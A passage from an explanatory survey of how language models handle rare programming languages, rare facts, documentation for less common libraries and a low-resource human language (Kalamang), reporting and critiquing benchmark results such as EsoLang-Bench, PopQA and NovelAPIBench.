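Scores are lower in less popular languages, but they don't fall in proportion to the number of repositories. Racket has nearly a thousand times fewer repositories than Python, yet the models still solved between 28% and 52% of the Racket problems. Gleam has only about eight times fewer than Racket, but its scores are 1% or less. This drop is less strange than it looks, because the repository counts date from July 2025. Before March 2024, GitHub held only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 for MoonBit. The models' training data contained almost no MoonBit, and most of any Gleam code in it predated the language's first stable version.

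Among the established languages, models don't always do better in the more popular one either. Lua has about half as many repositories as R, but the models did better in Lua in 11 of the 12 comparisons (four models on three sets of problems). Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python. The theory of Huang and colleagues leaves out this kind of borrowing from common material.

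The results for o3-mini, which thinks before it answers, resemble o1's on rare ciphers. It scored 84% in Haskell and 89% in Python, while GPT-4o was 24 points worse in Haskell. Thinking isn't sufficient, since Qwen 3 can also think and scored only 27%. In Gleam, o3-mini did no better than the others, because thinking can't supply syntax that a model has hardly seen.

Giagnorio and colleagues sorted incorrect programs into those with syntax errors and those that were syntactically valid but crashed or failed a test. In Gleam and MoonBit, most failures were syntax errors, with about two-thirds for GPT-4o and up to 90% for o3-mini in Gleam. In the other languages, the share was typically below 10%, except in Java, where it was around 30%, perhaps because Java requires so many declarations.

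On the two easier sets, the models solved between 5% and 20% of the Gleam and MoonBit problems. Some of these problems require little knowledge of the language. One MBPP problem is to compute the volume of a cube. The prompt supplies the function's opening line, so the model only has to write `return l * l * l;`, which is also valid Java. Solved examples, retrieved documentation and further training all raised the scores on both languages, though not to the level of the Python scores.

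### Newer models and other rare languages

Later studies with stronger models found the same gap, though it was smaller for the best model. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) translated 155 HumanEval problems into Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024. Without documentation, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 3.2% of them, Qwen3-Max solved 7.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.2%. Claude may have seen more Cangjie in training, or it may be better at guessing from similar languages, but the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

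Shen and colleagues also report how many programs compiled, meaning they passed the language's own checks on grammar and types. Claude's programs compiled for 77 problems and were correct for 70 of them, while Qwen3-Max's compiled for 14 and were correct for 12. The models could nearly always work out how to solve the problem but usually failed to write the solution in Cangjie. In another test, each model had to fix one bug in each of 32 Cangjie programs that already compiled. All three fixed 56% to 66% of them, still without documentation. They presumably managed this because the prompt now contained the syntax they needed.

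Form is a rare language, though it dates from 1984. Particle physicists use it to simplify algebraic expressions with millions of terms. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, gave models 100 programming tasks in Form, with one attempt each and no documentation. No model wrote a program that ran, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which have 756 billion parameters. Without documentation, the models scored above zero only on 32 harder tasks, where another language model gave credit for partial solutions.

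This evidence is weaker than the Cangjie result. Chargeishvili assumes, without counting, that Form is almost absent from training text, and the tests left out the leading closed models. Habits learned from other languages also don't always work in Form. For example, it has no built-in function for differentiation, and a loop that keeps adding to an expression needs a `.sort` command between rounds.

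The best models now seem to have little trouble with languages that are merely uncommon. In *aoc 2025 llm benchmark recap*, a programmer's informal test on puzzles from a 2025 contest, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 solved every puzzle on the first try in 12 languages, including OCaml and Elm, while weaker models did worst in OCaml and ReScript. Agents that can read specifications and run their code can even work in MoonBit. In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build complete programs in MoonBit, and GPT-5.3-codex finished 19 of 22.

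Repository counts also don't reflect the training that follows pre-training. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same contest problems in 12 common languages. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored between 66% and 72% in ten of them and lowest in Scala, at 54%. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 64% in Python and 3% in Rust. Rust has about a million repositories, so rarity in the pre-training text can hardly explain a gap that size. Ivanova and colleagues call it overfitting to Python, which suggests that the model's later training consisted largely of Python solutions.

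### Five languages made to be difficult

Sharma and Chopra chose esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles and almost nobody uses for work. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their values. Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters that the computer can read in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to functions. A Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play.

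The benchmark has 80 problems in four tiers of 20, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A problem counts as solved only if the program passes all six tests. In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved 79. For the esoteric languages, the prompt also included 80 to 140 lines of documentation covering every instruction, with worked examples and common mistakes. Even so, the best result from documentation alone was 5 of the 80 problems (6.2%), by o4-mini in Befunge-98.

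The highest score under any prompting method was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 only when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results. The best scores in the other languages were 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and zero in Whitespace. No model solved a problem outside the easiest tier.

Each response had a limit of 32,000 tokens. If thinking counted towards it, as is common, the limit may have cut off some of the long reasoning that unfamiliar tasks require.

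Sharma and Chopra sorted GPT-5.4's failures by cause. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 15% to 20% were programs that the interpreter (the software that runs the code) rejected, and 35% to 60% ran but gave wrong output. The model typically had the right algorithm but made mistakes translating it into code, such as stopping one memory cell too far along. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of the attempts never started running. In Shakespeare, the model had characters speak before they entered the stage.

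They attribute this to rarity, saying that models fail at grammar in the rarest languages and at logic in the less rare ones. Their repository counts don't quite fit, because Befunge-98 has 86 and Whitespace has 125. A simpler explanation is that some languages reject more programs as ungrammatical than others. Brainfuck ignores every character that isn't a command, so its only possible grammatical error is an unmatched bracket.

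The Whitespace language ignores visible characters, as Sharma and Chopra note, but their interpreter rejected any program that contained one. GPT-5.4 added an English introduction and formatting marks to its attempts even when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The interpreter's stricter rule therefore accounts for part of the 100% rejection rate, though few of these programs would have worked without it, because the spaces in an English sentence also count as commands.

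### Scarcity or difficulty?

Adding two numbers shows how much of the difficulty comes from the languages themselves. In Python it takes one line. In Brainfuck, one model's first attempt was `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which reads two characters, adds their codes one unit at a time, and prints the character with the resulting code. Given the input "5 7", it reads the "5" and the space, whose codes are 53 and 32, and prints character 85, the letter U, instead of 12. A correct program has to skip the space, assemble numbers of several digits, handle minus signs and turn the sum back into digits, all with eight commands, which would be laborious even for someone who knew Brainfuck by heart.

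Gleam, MoonBit and Cangjie avoid this problem because they are designed for everyday work and share most of their ideas with established languages. Gleam, for example, is a functional language, meaning that its programs consist mainly of functions and avoid changing variables. Haskell is also functional, and the four models in Giagnorio and colleagues' study solved between 27% and 84% of the hardest problems in it. The performance gap between Haskell and Gleam is therefore better evidence of how training data affects performance than the gap between Python and Brainfuck.

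A score near zero in Gleam only confirms that the models had not learned the language, because nobody could write correct Gleam without having seen it. The prompts for the esoteric languages, however, included documentation, so those problems test whether a model can use a language from its description. GPT-5.4 still failed at least 75 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, even though its prompt included every command.

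In an appendix, Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone doesn't push scores across a whole benchmark into single digits. They note that AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found new mathematical results, including a way to multiply 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Models also stay accurate in mainstream languages with less training text, such as Rust. When researchers make a task harder by nesting functions more deeply, accuracy declines gradually. On a test of recognising convex functions, for example, a score that combines precision and recall fell from about 1.0 at a depth of 2 to about 0.2 at a depth of 100.

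Most of this doesn't answer the objection, which is that the languages may be hard to write in, not that the 80 problems are hard. The mathematical systems worked in notations that suit mathematics. Rust is more relevant, but its designers didn't set out to make it awkward. Earlier in the same paper, Sharma and Chopra themselves give two reasons why the benchmark is hard, and they rank exotic syntax above scarce training text.

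They concede that they can't see the models' training data and that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment. They suggest inventing a small language, keeping the complexity of its syntax fixed and varying how much of it a model sees in training. Gaber and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ordinary text, using two copies of English.

Models can also solve some problems in these languages. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), six agents could run code while working on the same problems in four of the languages, and average scores ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%.

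### When solved examples help

Sharma and Chopra also added three solved easy problems to the prompt. They report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Across all models and languages, the scores in their table imply a smaller gain of 0.25 points, from 26 successes in 2,000 attempts without the examples to 31 in 2,000 with them.

The paper describes these examples inconsistently. The main text says that they don't give away any test solutions, but an appendix identifies them by the numbers of benchmark problems. If the appendix is right, a model could have solved three problems in each language by copying from the prompt, but no model did so even once in Whitespace.

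An earlier study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025), found much larger gains. The researchers tested models on four unusual languages, including Pyth and Minipy, which are close to Python. They had a model write solutions, checked them by hand, and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. This raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% on a set of Pyth problems and from 51% to 65% on HumanEval problems in Minipy.

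Sharma and Chopra's explanation is that an example in Pyth lets a model reuse what it knows about Python, whereas Brainfuck offers nothing to reuse. Another early abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* concludes more broadly that examples in a prompt mainly activate what training has already taught, without any real learning. The two studies fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because they used different kinds of examples as well as different languages. Wang and colleagues inserted solutions to analogous problems, while Sharma and Chopra used basic programs, such as one that prints "Hello World". In any language, a solution to a similar problem gives a model a structure to adapt, which a "Hello World" program does not.

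## Retrieval for rare facts: what it gains and when it costs

Full documentation in the prompt barely helped models write Brainfuck, since they still had to build an entire program from it. A question about a fact is much easier once the right passage is in the prompt, because the model usually only has to find the answer and repeat it. Retrieval should therefore help most with rare facts, which models are worst at recalling, and in the first experiments it did. It also made models answer some questions about well-known subjects incorrectly when they would have got them right without it.

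### The first tests

Kandpal and colleagues had shown that a model's accuracy on a question closely follows the number of relevant training documents. They then repeated the test on GPT-Neo models, giving them each question from Natural Questions along with the 300 words around the answer in the right Wikipedia article. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts, and the trend reversed, with the models doing worse on questions with many relevant training documents than on those with few. The human annotators had shown the same pattern. This is probably because questions about rare facts tend to be simpler and articles about obscure subjects shorter.

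A real system has to find the passage first, so Kandpal and colleagues also used BM25 to retrieve three paragraphs from Wikipedia. GPT-Neo was more accurate with these paragraphs at every document count, again with the largest gains on rare facts. However, BM25 was slightly worse at finding the answer when a fact had few training documents. Retrieval therefore made accuracy depend much less on how often a fact appeared in training, but did not remove the dependence.

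In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at popular subjects. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by filling templates such as "In what city was … born?" with entries from Wikidata. They used a subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for its popularity, and counted a response as correct if it contained any accepted answer.

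GPT-3 (davinci-003), then one of the strongest models, answered about 35% of the questions closed-book, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% of those, so size made little difference there. (Kandpal and colleagues found that size helped more with rare facts, but they measured rarity differently.)

Mallen and colleagues then used either BM25 or Contriever, an embedding-based retriever, to choose one Wikipedia paragraph to put before each question. With Contriever, a GPT-Neo model of only 2.7 billion parameters beat davinci-003 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular questions. Davinci-003 gained 7 points overall with retrieval, but on popular subjects it gained nothing or got worse. This table divides davinci-003's answers by whether they were right with and without a paragraph from Contriever. The figures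 in brackets give the share of questions in each group whose paragraph contained an accepted answer.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 24% (83%) | 10% (14%) |
| Wrong closed-book | 17% (88%) | 49% (11%) |

For one question in ten, the model answered correctly without the retrieved paragraph but incorrectly with it. Those paragraphs rarely contained the answer, so in most cases the model had relied on irrelevant or misleading text instead of what it had learned in training.

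### When a search pays

A short formula gives the balance of gains and losses. Let h be the hit rate, u the reader's accuracy when it has the right passage, and d its accuracy when it has only wrong ones. Then

accuracy with retrieval = h·u + (1 − h)·d.

Retrieval is worth it when this exceeds the closed-book accuracy, c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h = 0.7, u = 0.9 and d = 0.2. Accuracy with retrieval is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Retrieval raises accuracy by 49 points on obscure subjects where c is 0.2, and lowers it by 11 points on famous ones where c is 0.8.

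Rearranging the formula gives the hit rate at which retrieval breaks even, (c − d)/(u − d). This is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, for the famous subjects and zero for the obscure ones, so even a poor retriever would help with obscure subjects. If c were above 0.9, no retriever could help, because the model would be more accurate from memory than with the right passage.

In the PopQA results for davinci-003 with Contriever, retrieval finds a good paragraph for about 42% of questions (h ≈ 0.42), calculated by weighting each group's share of good paragraphs by the group's size. The model correctly answers about 84% of the questions with a good paragraph (u ≈ 0.84) and about 10% of the rest (d ≈ 0.10). Overall accuracy is therefore about 0.41 with retrieval, against 0.34 without.

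The average hides two opposite effects. Where the paragraph contained the answer, accuracy rose from about 51% to 84%, which added 14 points to the overall score. Where it didn't, accuracy fell from about 22% to 10%, which took 7 points away. (The closed-book figures differ because the retriever tended to succeed on questions that the model could also answer from memory.)

Retrieval therefore lowers accuracy on popular facts only when the retriever misses and the reader relies on the bad passage. A reader that ignored every bad passage and answered from memory would lose nothing when the retriever missed, because its d would equal its closed-book accuracy on those questions.

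### Searching only for obscure subjects

Mallen and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Retrieval, skips the search for popular subjects. It retrieves a paragraph only if the subject's page views are below a threshold. For each kind of question (birthplace, film director and so on), they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a development set.

The best version used Contriever for questions below the threshold. Above it, davinci-003 wrote its own background passage before answering, a method called GenRead. Like thinking, this can bring out stored facts but adds no new information. This version got 46.5% of PopQA right, 5.3 points more than any method applied to every question. A system that always chose correctly between davinci-003's answer from memory and its answer with Contriever's paragraph would have reached 51%, the sum of the table's three groups with at least one right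 answer.

Adaptive Retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half, because fewer prompts contained a retrieved paragraph. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little, because they answered so few questions correctly on their own that searching almost every time worked best. The right threshold therefore depends on the model, and a developer would have to set it again for each new one.

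Page views rank obscure names poorly, as the comparison with OLMo's training text showed, but a threshold only has to separate well-known subjects from the rest. A bigger weakness is that page views measure the popularity of a subject, not of a particular fact about it. Models often know which country an obscure place is in, or can guess it from the name, and accuracy on such questions in PopQA hardly depended on popularity. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa et al., 2024) found that large models can retain common relations even for less common subjects, but are notably worse than retrievers on rare combinations of subject and relation. Its system therefore uses the frequency of both to decide whether to search.

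### Do stronger models still lose on popular facts?

A better retriever is enough to remove most of the loss. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-3.5 on PopQA with three retrievers. One was their own, a version of Contriever with extra training on questions about less popular subjects. The table compares subjects whose frequency is 10 to 100 with those above 10,000. A hit means one of the top ten passages contained an accepted answer.

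| Retriever | Rare: hit rate | Rare: accuracy | Frequent: hit rate | Frequent: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.7% | – | 50.3% |
| BM25 | 62.6% | 30.5% | 53.8% | 42.6% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 29.7% | 80.0% | 52.7% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 41.4% | 81.3% | 52.1% |

On frequent subjects, GPT-3.5 lost almost 8 points with BM25 but gained 2 with Contriever, which found the answer far more often for these subjects. On rare subjects, every retriever helped, and RPDR added nearly 19 points.

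Retrieval also narrows the differences between models. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026) gave five open models from 2023 and 2024 a subject and a relation, such as "educated at", and asked for the missing name. On a set designed for rare facts, the models scored 14% to 35% without retrieval and 59% to 61% with ten retrieved passages. The retriever also searches for other wordings of the relation, such as "alma mater", because a fact that appears only once or twice in a collection may not be worded as expected.

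The models that read the retrieved documents have improved too. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5, on 1,000 questions generated from Wikipedia articles of 2024 and 2025. The retriever searched the sources that those articles cite. On questions that required a single fact, the models scored 8% to 39% without retrieval and 74% to 84% with five retrieved documents. Some of the facts are newer than the models' training text, so part of that gain is due to recency rather than rarity.

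Do and colleagues also looked at questions that a model had answered correctly closed-book but for which the retriever did not return all the right documents. GPT-5 still answered 88% of these correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 69%. Based on the PopQA table, davinci-003 kept only about a third of its right answers when the retrieved paragraph lacked the answer.

This comparison exaggerates the improvement. In PopQA, a miss meant that the only retrieved paragraph lacked the answer. In the newer test, it meant that at least one cited source was missing, and the others may still have helped. GPT-5 got 54% of questions right even when it had failed them closed-book and the retriever had missed. Nevertheless, a higher d changes the result of the formula. If a reader with c = 0.8 keeps 88% of its right answers after a miss, d is at least 0.70. With d = 0.70 and the earlier illustrative values of h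 and u, accuracy with retrieval is 0.63 + 0.21 = 0.84, so the loss of 11 points becomes a gain of 4.

Results from search-augmented models fit this estimate. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool, which they could use up to ten times per question. On the easiest group of answerable questions (for example, "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?"), average accuracy rose from 74% without search to 81% with it. All nine models improved, including OpenAI's o4-mini, which went from 83% to 88%.

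None of these tests of newer readers sorts questions by popularity, so they can't rule out a small loss on the most famous subjects. *KERAG* (2025) suggests that popular subjects still cause a different problem. Its system retrieves facts from a knowledge graph, a database of subjects and the relations between them. On the Head-to-Tail questions of Sun and colleagues, the system did worse on the most popular subjects, because the graph contains so much about them and many of their names are ambiguous. By contrast, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (70B) still became less accurate as subjects became rarer, even with retrieved facts.

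### Letting the model decide

Even when a search doesn't reduce accuracy, it takes time and money, so a system should avoid unnecessary searches. Page views can't help it decide whether a question about a company's internal manuals needs one. Most later methods rely on the model or on a trained classifier instead, and *L-RAG* (2026) compares three of them. Self-RAG trains the language model itself to produce special tokens that determine when to search. Adaptive-RAG trains a separate classifier to sort questions into those that need no search, one search or several. FLARE needs no training and searches when the probabilities of the tokens that the model generates fall below a threshold.

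*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) points out that a classifier learns what is difficult for one model, so it may misjudge another. Methods such as FLARE work only if the model is uncertain when it should be. That is doubtful for rare facts, since the small models trained on invented biographies gave overconfident answers about people who were not in their training data. The review *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) lists insufficient analysis of what models have already learned among the main limitations of retrieval today.

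There is some evidence from mathematics that a model's own choice of whether to search is informative. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model that could search while solving school word problems did so on only 7% of them. Its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.2%, a gain of only about 15 problems out of 1,319. It was most accurate on the problems where it chose not to search, which is partly what one would expect if it searched on the harder problems.

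Current systems often search in rounds. They retrieve a few passages, reason about them and then decide whether to look for more, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The survey reports that adaptive retrieval in general avoids unnecessary searches and often improves the answers.

Models tend to keep searching after it stops helping. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, accuracy jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off, while resource use per correct response (counting generated tokens, input tokens and search calls) kept rising. Across the nine models tested, search roughly doubled resource use per correct response.

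Search can also make a model less likely to say that a question has no answer. Half of Xie and colleagues' 1,188 questions were unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, or too vague to answer. With search, eight of the nine models declined fewer of these, but the effect was modest for most of them. More than half of the average drop came from Hermes 3 with 3 billion parameters, which went from declining 61% to 28%. The other eight went from about 53% to 50% on average. The decision formula leaves out this effect because it counts only right answers to questions that have them.

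### A memory for rare words

Retrieval can also help models with the grammar of rare words, where they need no new fact. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) added a memory of training text to two GPT-2 models. For each position in that text, the memory stores the model's internal representation of the preceding words and the token that came next. To predict a token, the system finds the 16 stored contexts most similar to the current one and turns their next tokens into a probability distribution. The final prediction weights this distribution at 25% and the model's own at 75%.

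The test items are pairs of sentences like White and Arase's, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for the larger model, which has 1.5 billion parameters:

| | Common words: without / with memory | Rare words: without / with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 96% / 95% | 71% / 83% |
| Questions with "who", "what" and so on | 93% / 93% | 69% / 74% |
| Relative clauses | 89% / 95% | 41% / 70% |

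The accuracy gap between sentences with common words and those with rare words shrank on all three constructions, from 25 to 12 points on agreement, from 24 to 19 on questions and from 48 to 25 on relative clauses. The gap also narrowed for the smaller model, trained on 50 million words of child-directed speech, whose accuracy rose by 14 points on sentences with rare words and barely changed on those with common ones. Both models still scored lower on sentences with rare words in every construction.

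The benefit came mainly from sentences with the same structure as the test item. Retrieving sentences by similar meaning alone mostly had no effect or made the models worse. Randomly chosen sentences with the right structure helped more than sentences with similar meaning but the wrong structure.

Liu and Kim caution that they tested only three English constructions and two models, both small by current standards. White and Arase tested much larger models, which did barely worse on rare words even without such a memory, so retrieval could help little with those words.

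## Reference documentation for rare technical tasks

To find the unit of Tidemark's `gap` setting, a model needs one line of one page. Suppose instead the sports centre wants a program that reads its bookings, joins those less than 15 minutes apart and writes a weekly report. The request describes bookings and reports, so the retriever has to find pages for functions the request doesn't name. The model then has to choose between similar functions, give each one the right arguments, pass its result in a form the next function accepts, and avoid applying conventions from better-known libraries. If the program needs six Tidemark functions and the model has an independent 90% chance of calling each one correctly from its page, it will get all six right only 53% of the time.

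Full documentation helped little with the esoteric languages, but it helps much more when the model already knows the programming language and lacks only the names and settings of some functions.

### Manuals for Bash and Python

*DocPrompting* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2022) was among the first papers to give models retrieved manuals for writing code. One of its tests used Bash, a language for typing commands to an operating system. The data consisted of 9,187 English requests paired with Bash commands, taken from tldr, a volunteer project that writes short help pages. No command in the test set appeared in the training set. The retriever picked a manual and then ten paragraphs from it.

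With these manual paragraphs, a fine-tuned T5 model named the right command for 30% of requests, up from 10% without them, and got the whole line exactly right for 9%, up from under 1%. Codex, the strongest model tested, improved only from 8.9% to 9.3% on whole lines. But when Codex was told which command to use, the manual raised its score from 22% to 32%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the right command.

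Zhou and colleagues also tried retrieving worked examples from the training set instead of manuals. This didn't help a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, which got 2.8% of lines exactly right with the examples, 3.1% with nothing retrieved and 9.1% with the manuals. The examples all showed other commands, so they couldn't contain the options the test commands needed.

One Python request was to save a table to a file without its column names. The model correctly called `to_csv` but added `skiprows=1`, which is an option of `read_csv`. The retriever had returned the pages for both functions, and the model mixed them up.

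### Four less common libraries

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, tested documentation for 1,017 functions from four Python libraries: Polars, for tables of data; GeoPandas, for maps; Ibis, which gives programmers one way to query many kinds of database; and Ivy, which gives them one way to use many machine-learning libraries. Each is imported by fewer than 100,000 Python files on GitHub, compared with more than 5 million for Pandas, the standard library for tables.

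Chen and colleagues made one task per function by taking a code example from its documentation and deleting the line that called the function. The model was given the rest of the code and the expected output and had to write the missing line. In the task for Ivy's `add`, the code defined `x` as the list [1, 2, 3] and `y` as [4, 5, 6], the expected output was [5, 7, 9], and the answer was `ivy.add(x, y)`.

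GPT-4o mini and three open models did the tasks with no documentation, with the five pages that BM25 ranked highest, and with only the page for the right function. This table gives the four models' average scores in the first two conditions, along with scores for 139 Pandas functions:

| Library | Files that import it | No documentation | Five retrieved pages | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
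| Polars | 42,800 | 18% | 59% | 220% |
| Ibis | 14,800 | 19% | 57% | 195% |
| GeoPandas | 84,500 | 22% | 63% | 189% |
| Ivy | 30,500 | 41% | 76% | 83% |
| Pandas | over 5 million | 56% | 80% | 42% |

The gains on the four less common libraries are similar in percentage points, at 34 to 41, but the relative gains range from 83% to 220%. Ivy's relative gain is small mainly because the models started with a higher score on it. Its functions mirror those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are very common in training text.

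With only the right page in the prompt, the three stronger models usually solved about 85% of the tasks or more. For the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder, adding the five retrieved pages turned 45% of all tasks from failures into successes. Another 12% failed because the retriever missed the right page, and about 4% went from successes to failures. When the right page was among the five and the model still failed, it usually chose a similar function, such as `ends_with` instead of `starts_with`. None of the models could use Polars's `ewm_std`, which has eight parameters, even with its page in the prompt.

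BM25 was the best retriever. When the pages included their code examples, it ranked the right page in the top five for 72% to 94% of tasks. An OpenAI embedding model did so for 21% to 72%, and an open embedding model did worse.

### Which part of the page helps

Each page describes the function, lists its parameters and gives at least one code example. Chen and colleagues removed these parts in turn. Removing the descriptions barely changed scores, and removing the parameter lists raised some slightly. Removing the code examples lowered the Qwen model's scores on the four libraries from 66–82% to 22–39%.

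Much of that fall came from the retriever, which found the right page for at most a third of tasks once the examples were removed. When Chen and colleagues put the right page in the prompt themselves, removing its examples lowered the Qwen model's scores less, from 79–90% to 56–84%.

A serious weakness of these tests is that each page still contained the example that the task came from. Whenever the retriever found the right page, the missing line was in the prompt and the model could copy it. The overlap also favoured BM25, because most of the query repeated a passage from the page word for word. Chen and colleagues left the examples in deliberately to find the upper limit of what retrieval can do, so the 83% to 220% gains overstate what a programmer with a new problem would see.

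A second test therefore used 133 Ivy functions whose documentation has several examples. The model received the right page without having to search for it, and the page now contained a different example from the one used to create the task.

| Model | No documentation | Full page, different example | Page without examples | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32B | 56% | 83% | 84% | 77% |
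| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 79% | 83% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 41% | 69% | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7B | 44% | 66% | 78% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 58% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

Documentation still added 22 to 35 points, so its benefit doesn't depend on copying the answer. But four of the five models solved more tasks without the example than with it. The difference was one task for the larger Qwen model and 16 for the smaller one. Weaker models tended to copy settings from the example that were wrong for the task. Even the larger Qwen model once copied "VALID" where the task needed "SAME", but it got the task right after Chen and colleagues added four more examples, two with each setting. The last model in the table, which reasons before it answers, solved two more tasks with the example than without it.

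Examples therefore mattered in the main test partly because models copied from them. Ivy is also the library where a model needs examples least, because it can use what it knows about PyTorch. The second test doesn't show how well a description alone would work for a library like Tidemark, which doesn't resemble any popular library.

Chen and colleagues also tested plain-English requests on Polars. BM25 found the right page for only 31% of these tasks, but the average score still rose from 21% to 43% with the retrieved pages, or to 28% if the pages had no examples. GPT-4o had written each request from the example on the page, so the examples still matched the tasks unusually well.

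### Examples against signatures

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, designed a test around what a given model doesn't know. They collected functions that 20 Python libraries had added or changed since December 2023, had a language model write tasks for them, and kept only the tasks that Qwen 2.5 Coder (7 billion parameters) failed three times without help. This left 1,670 tasks on 856 functions. They then gave the model different kinds of information about the function it needed:

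| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Description of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of these | 71.4% |

The description alone probably did so badly because a program needs the function's exact name, which a general description of its behaviour may not include. Giving the model only the name cut the share of tasks on which it picked the wrong function from 83% to 42%.

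A language model wrote both the examples and the tasks from the same material, so the examples could resemble the tasks more closely than real examples resemble real problems. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with new examples that were not used to make the tasks. Scores fell, but the main findings held. Five other models also did better with examples than with the name and parameters, by 18 to 25 points on the tasks that all the models shared.

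These results are compatible with those from Bash, because the examples that did not help there were of other commands, while Liu and colleagues supplied examples of the function itself. Adding parameters to the examples raised the score from 61% to 71% for functions that a library had changed, but by less than one point for new functions. An example shows one correct call, but may not reveal which part of the call has changed.

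Source code can partly replace documentation. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) tested four models on 100 questions about well-known Python libraries whose answers appeared only in the documentation. Access to the code raised the models' average score by 0.23, and adding the documentation raised it by only another 0.07. However, the models already scored 0.56 to 0.68 without either, so they knew these libraries far better than they would know a rare one.

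### A language from a grammar book

The same question about examples and explanations arises in translation into a rare human language, where familiar programming conventions can't help. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and no presence on the internet, according to *LLMs for Translation* (2025). Tanzer and colleagues used it for a test called *Machine Translation from One Book* (2024). A model receives a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, and then has to translate new sentences. Tanzer and colleagues concluded that models that can fit a whole book in the prompt can learn to translate this way.

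The grammar has about 500 pages of explanations and example sentences, with more than a thousand examples. Many examples have a gloss, a word-by-word analysis. In one, `sor=at` has the gloss "fish=OBJ", meaning that `sor` is "fish" and `=at` marks it as the object of the verb.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, separated the book's examples from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

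| Material in the prompt | Length (thousand words) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81.3 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18.3 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99.6 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples reformatted, with glosses | 22.7 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Five retrieved sentences per word | 0.8 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

For translation into English, the book's examples alone did as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but its lead shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues formatted each example as a sentence, its gloss and its translation. Retrieval gave the best result into Kalamang. For each word of the input, a program picked five sentences from the book with similar strings of letters, and these sentences totaled less than a hundredth of the book's length.

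Aycock and colleagues also found that the scores closely followed the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt. The explanations quote Kalamang words too, so they may have helped mostly by adding vocabulary. This analysis compares fairly few prompts on 100 short sentences, so it can't rule out a small benefit from the explanations themselves.

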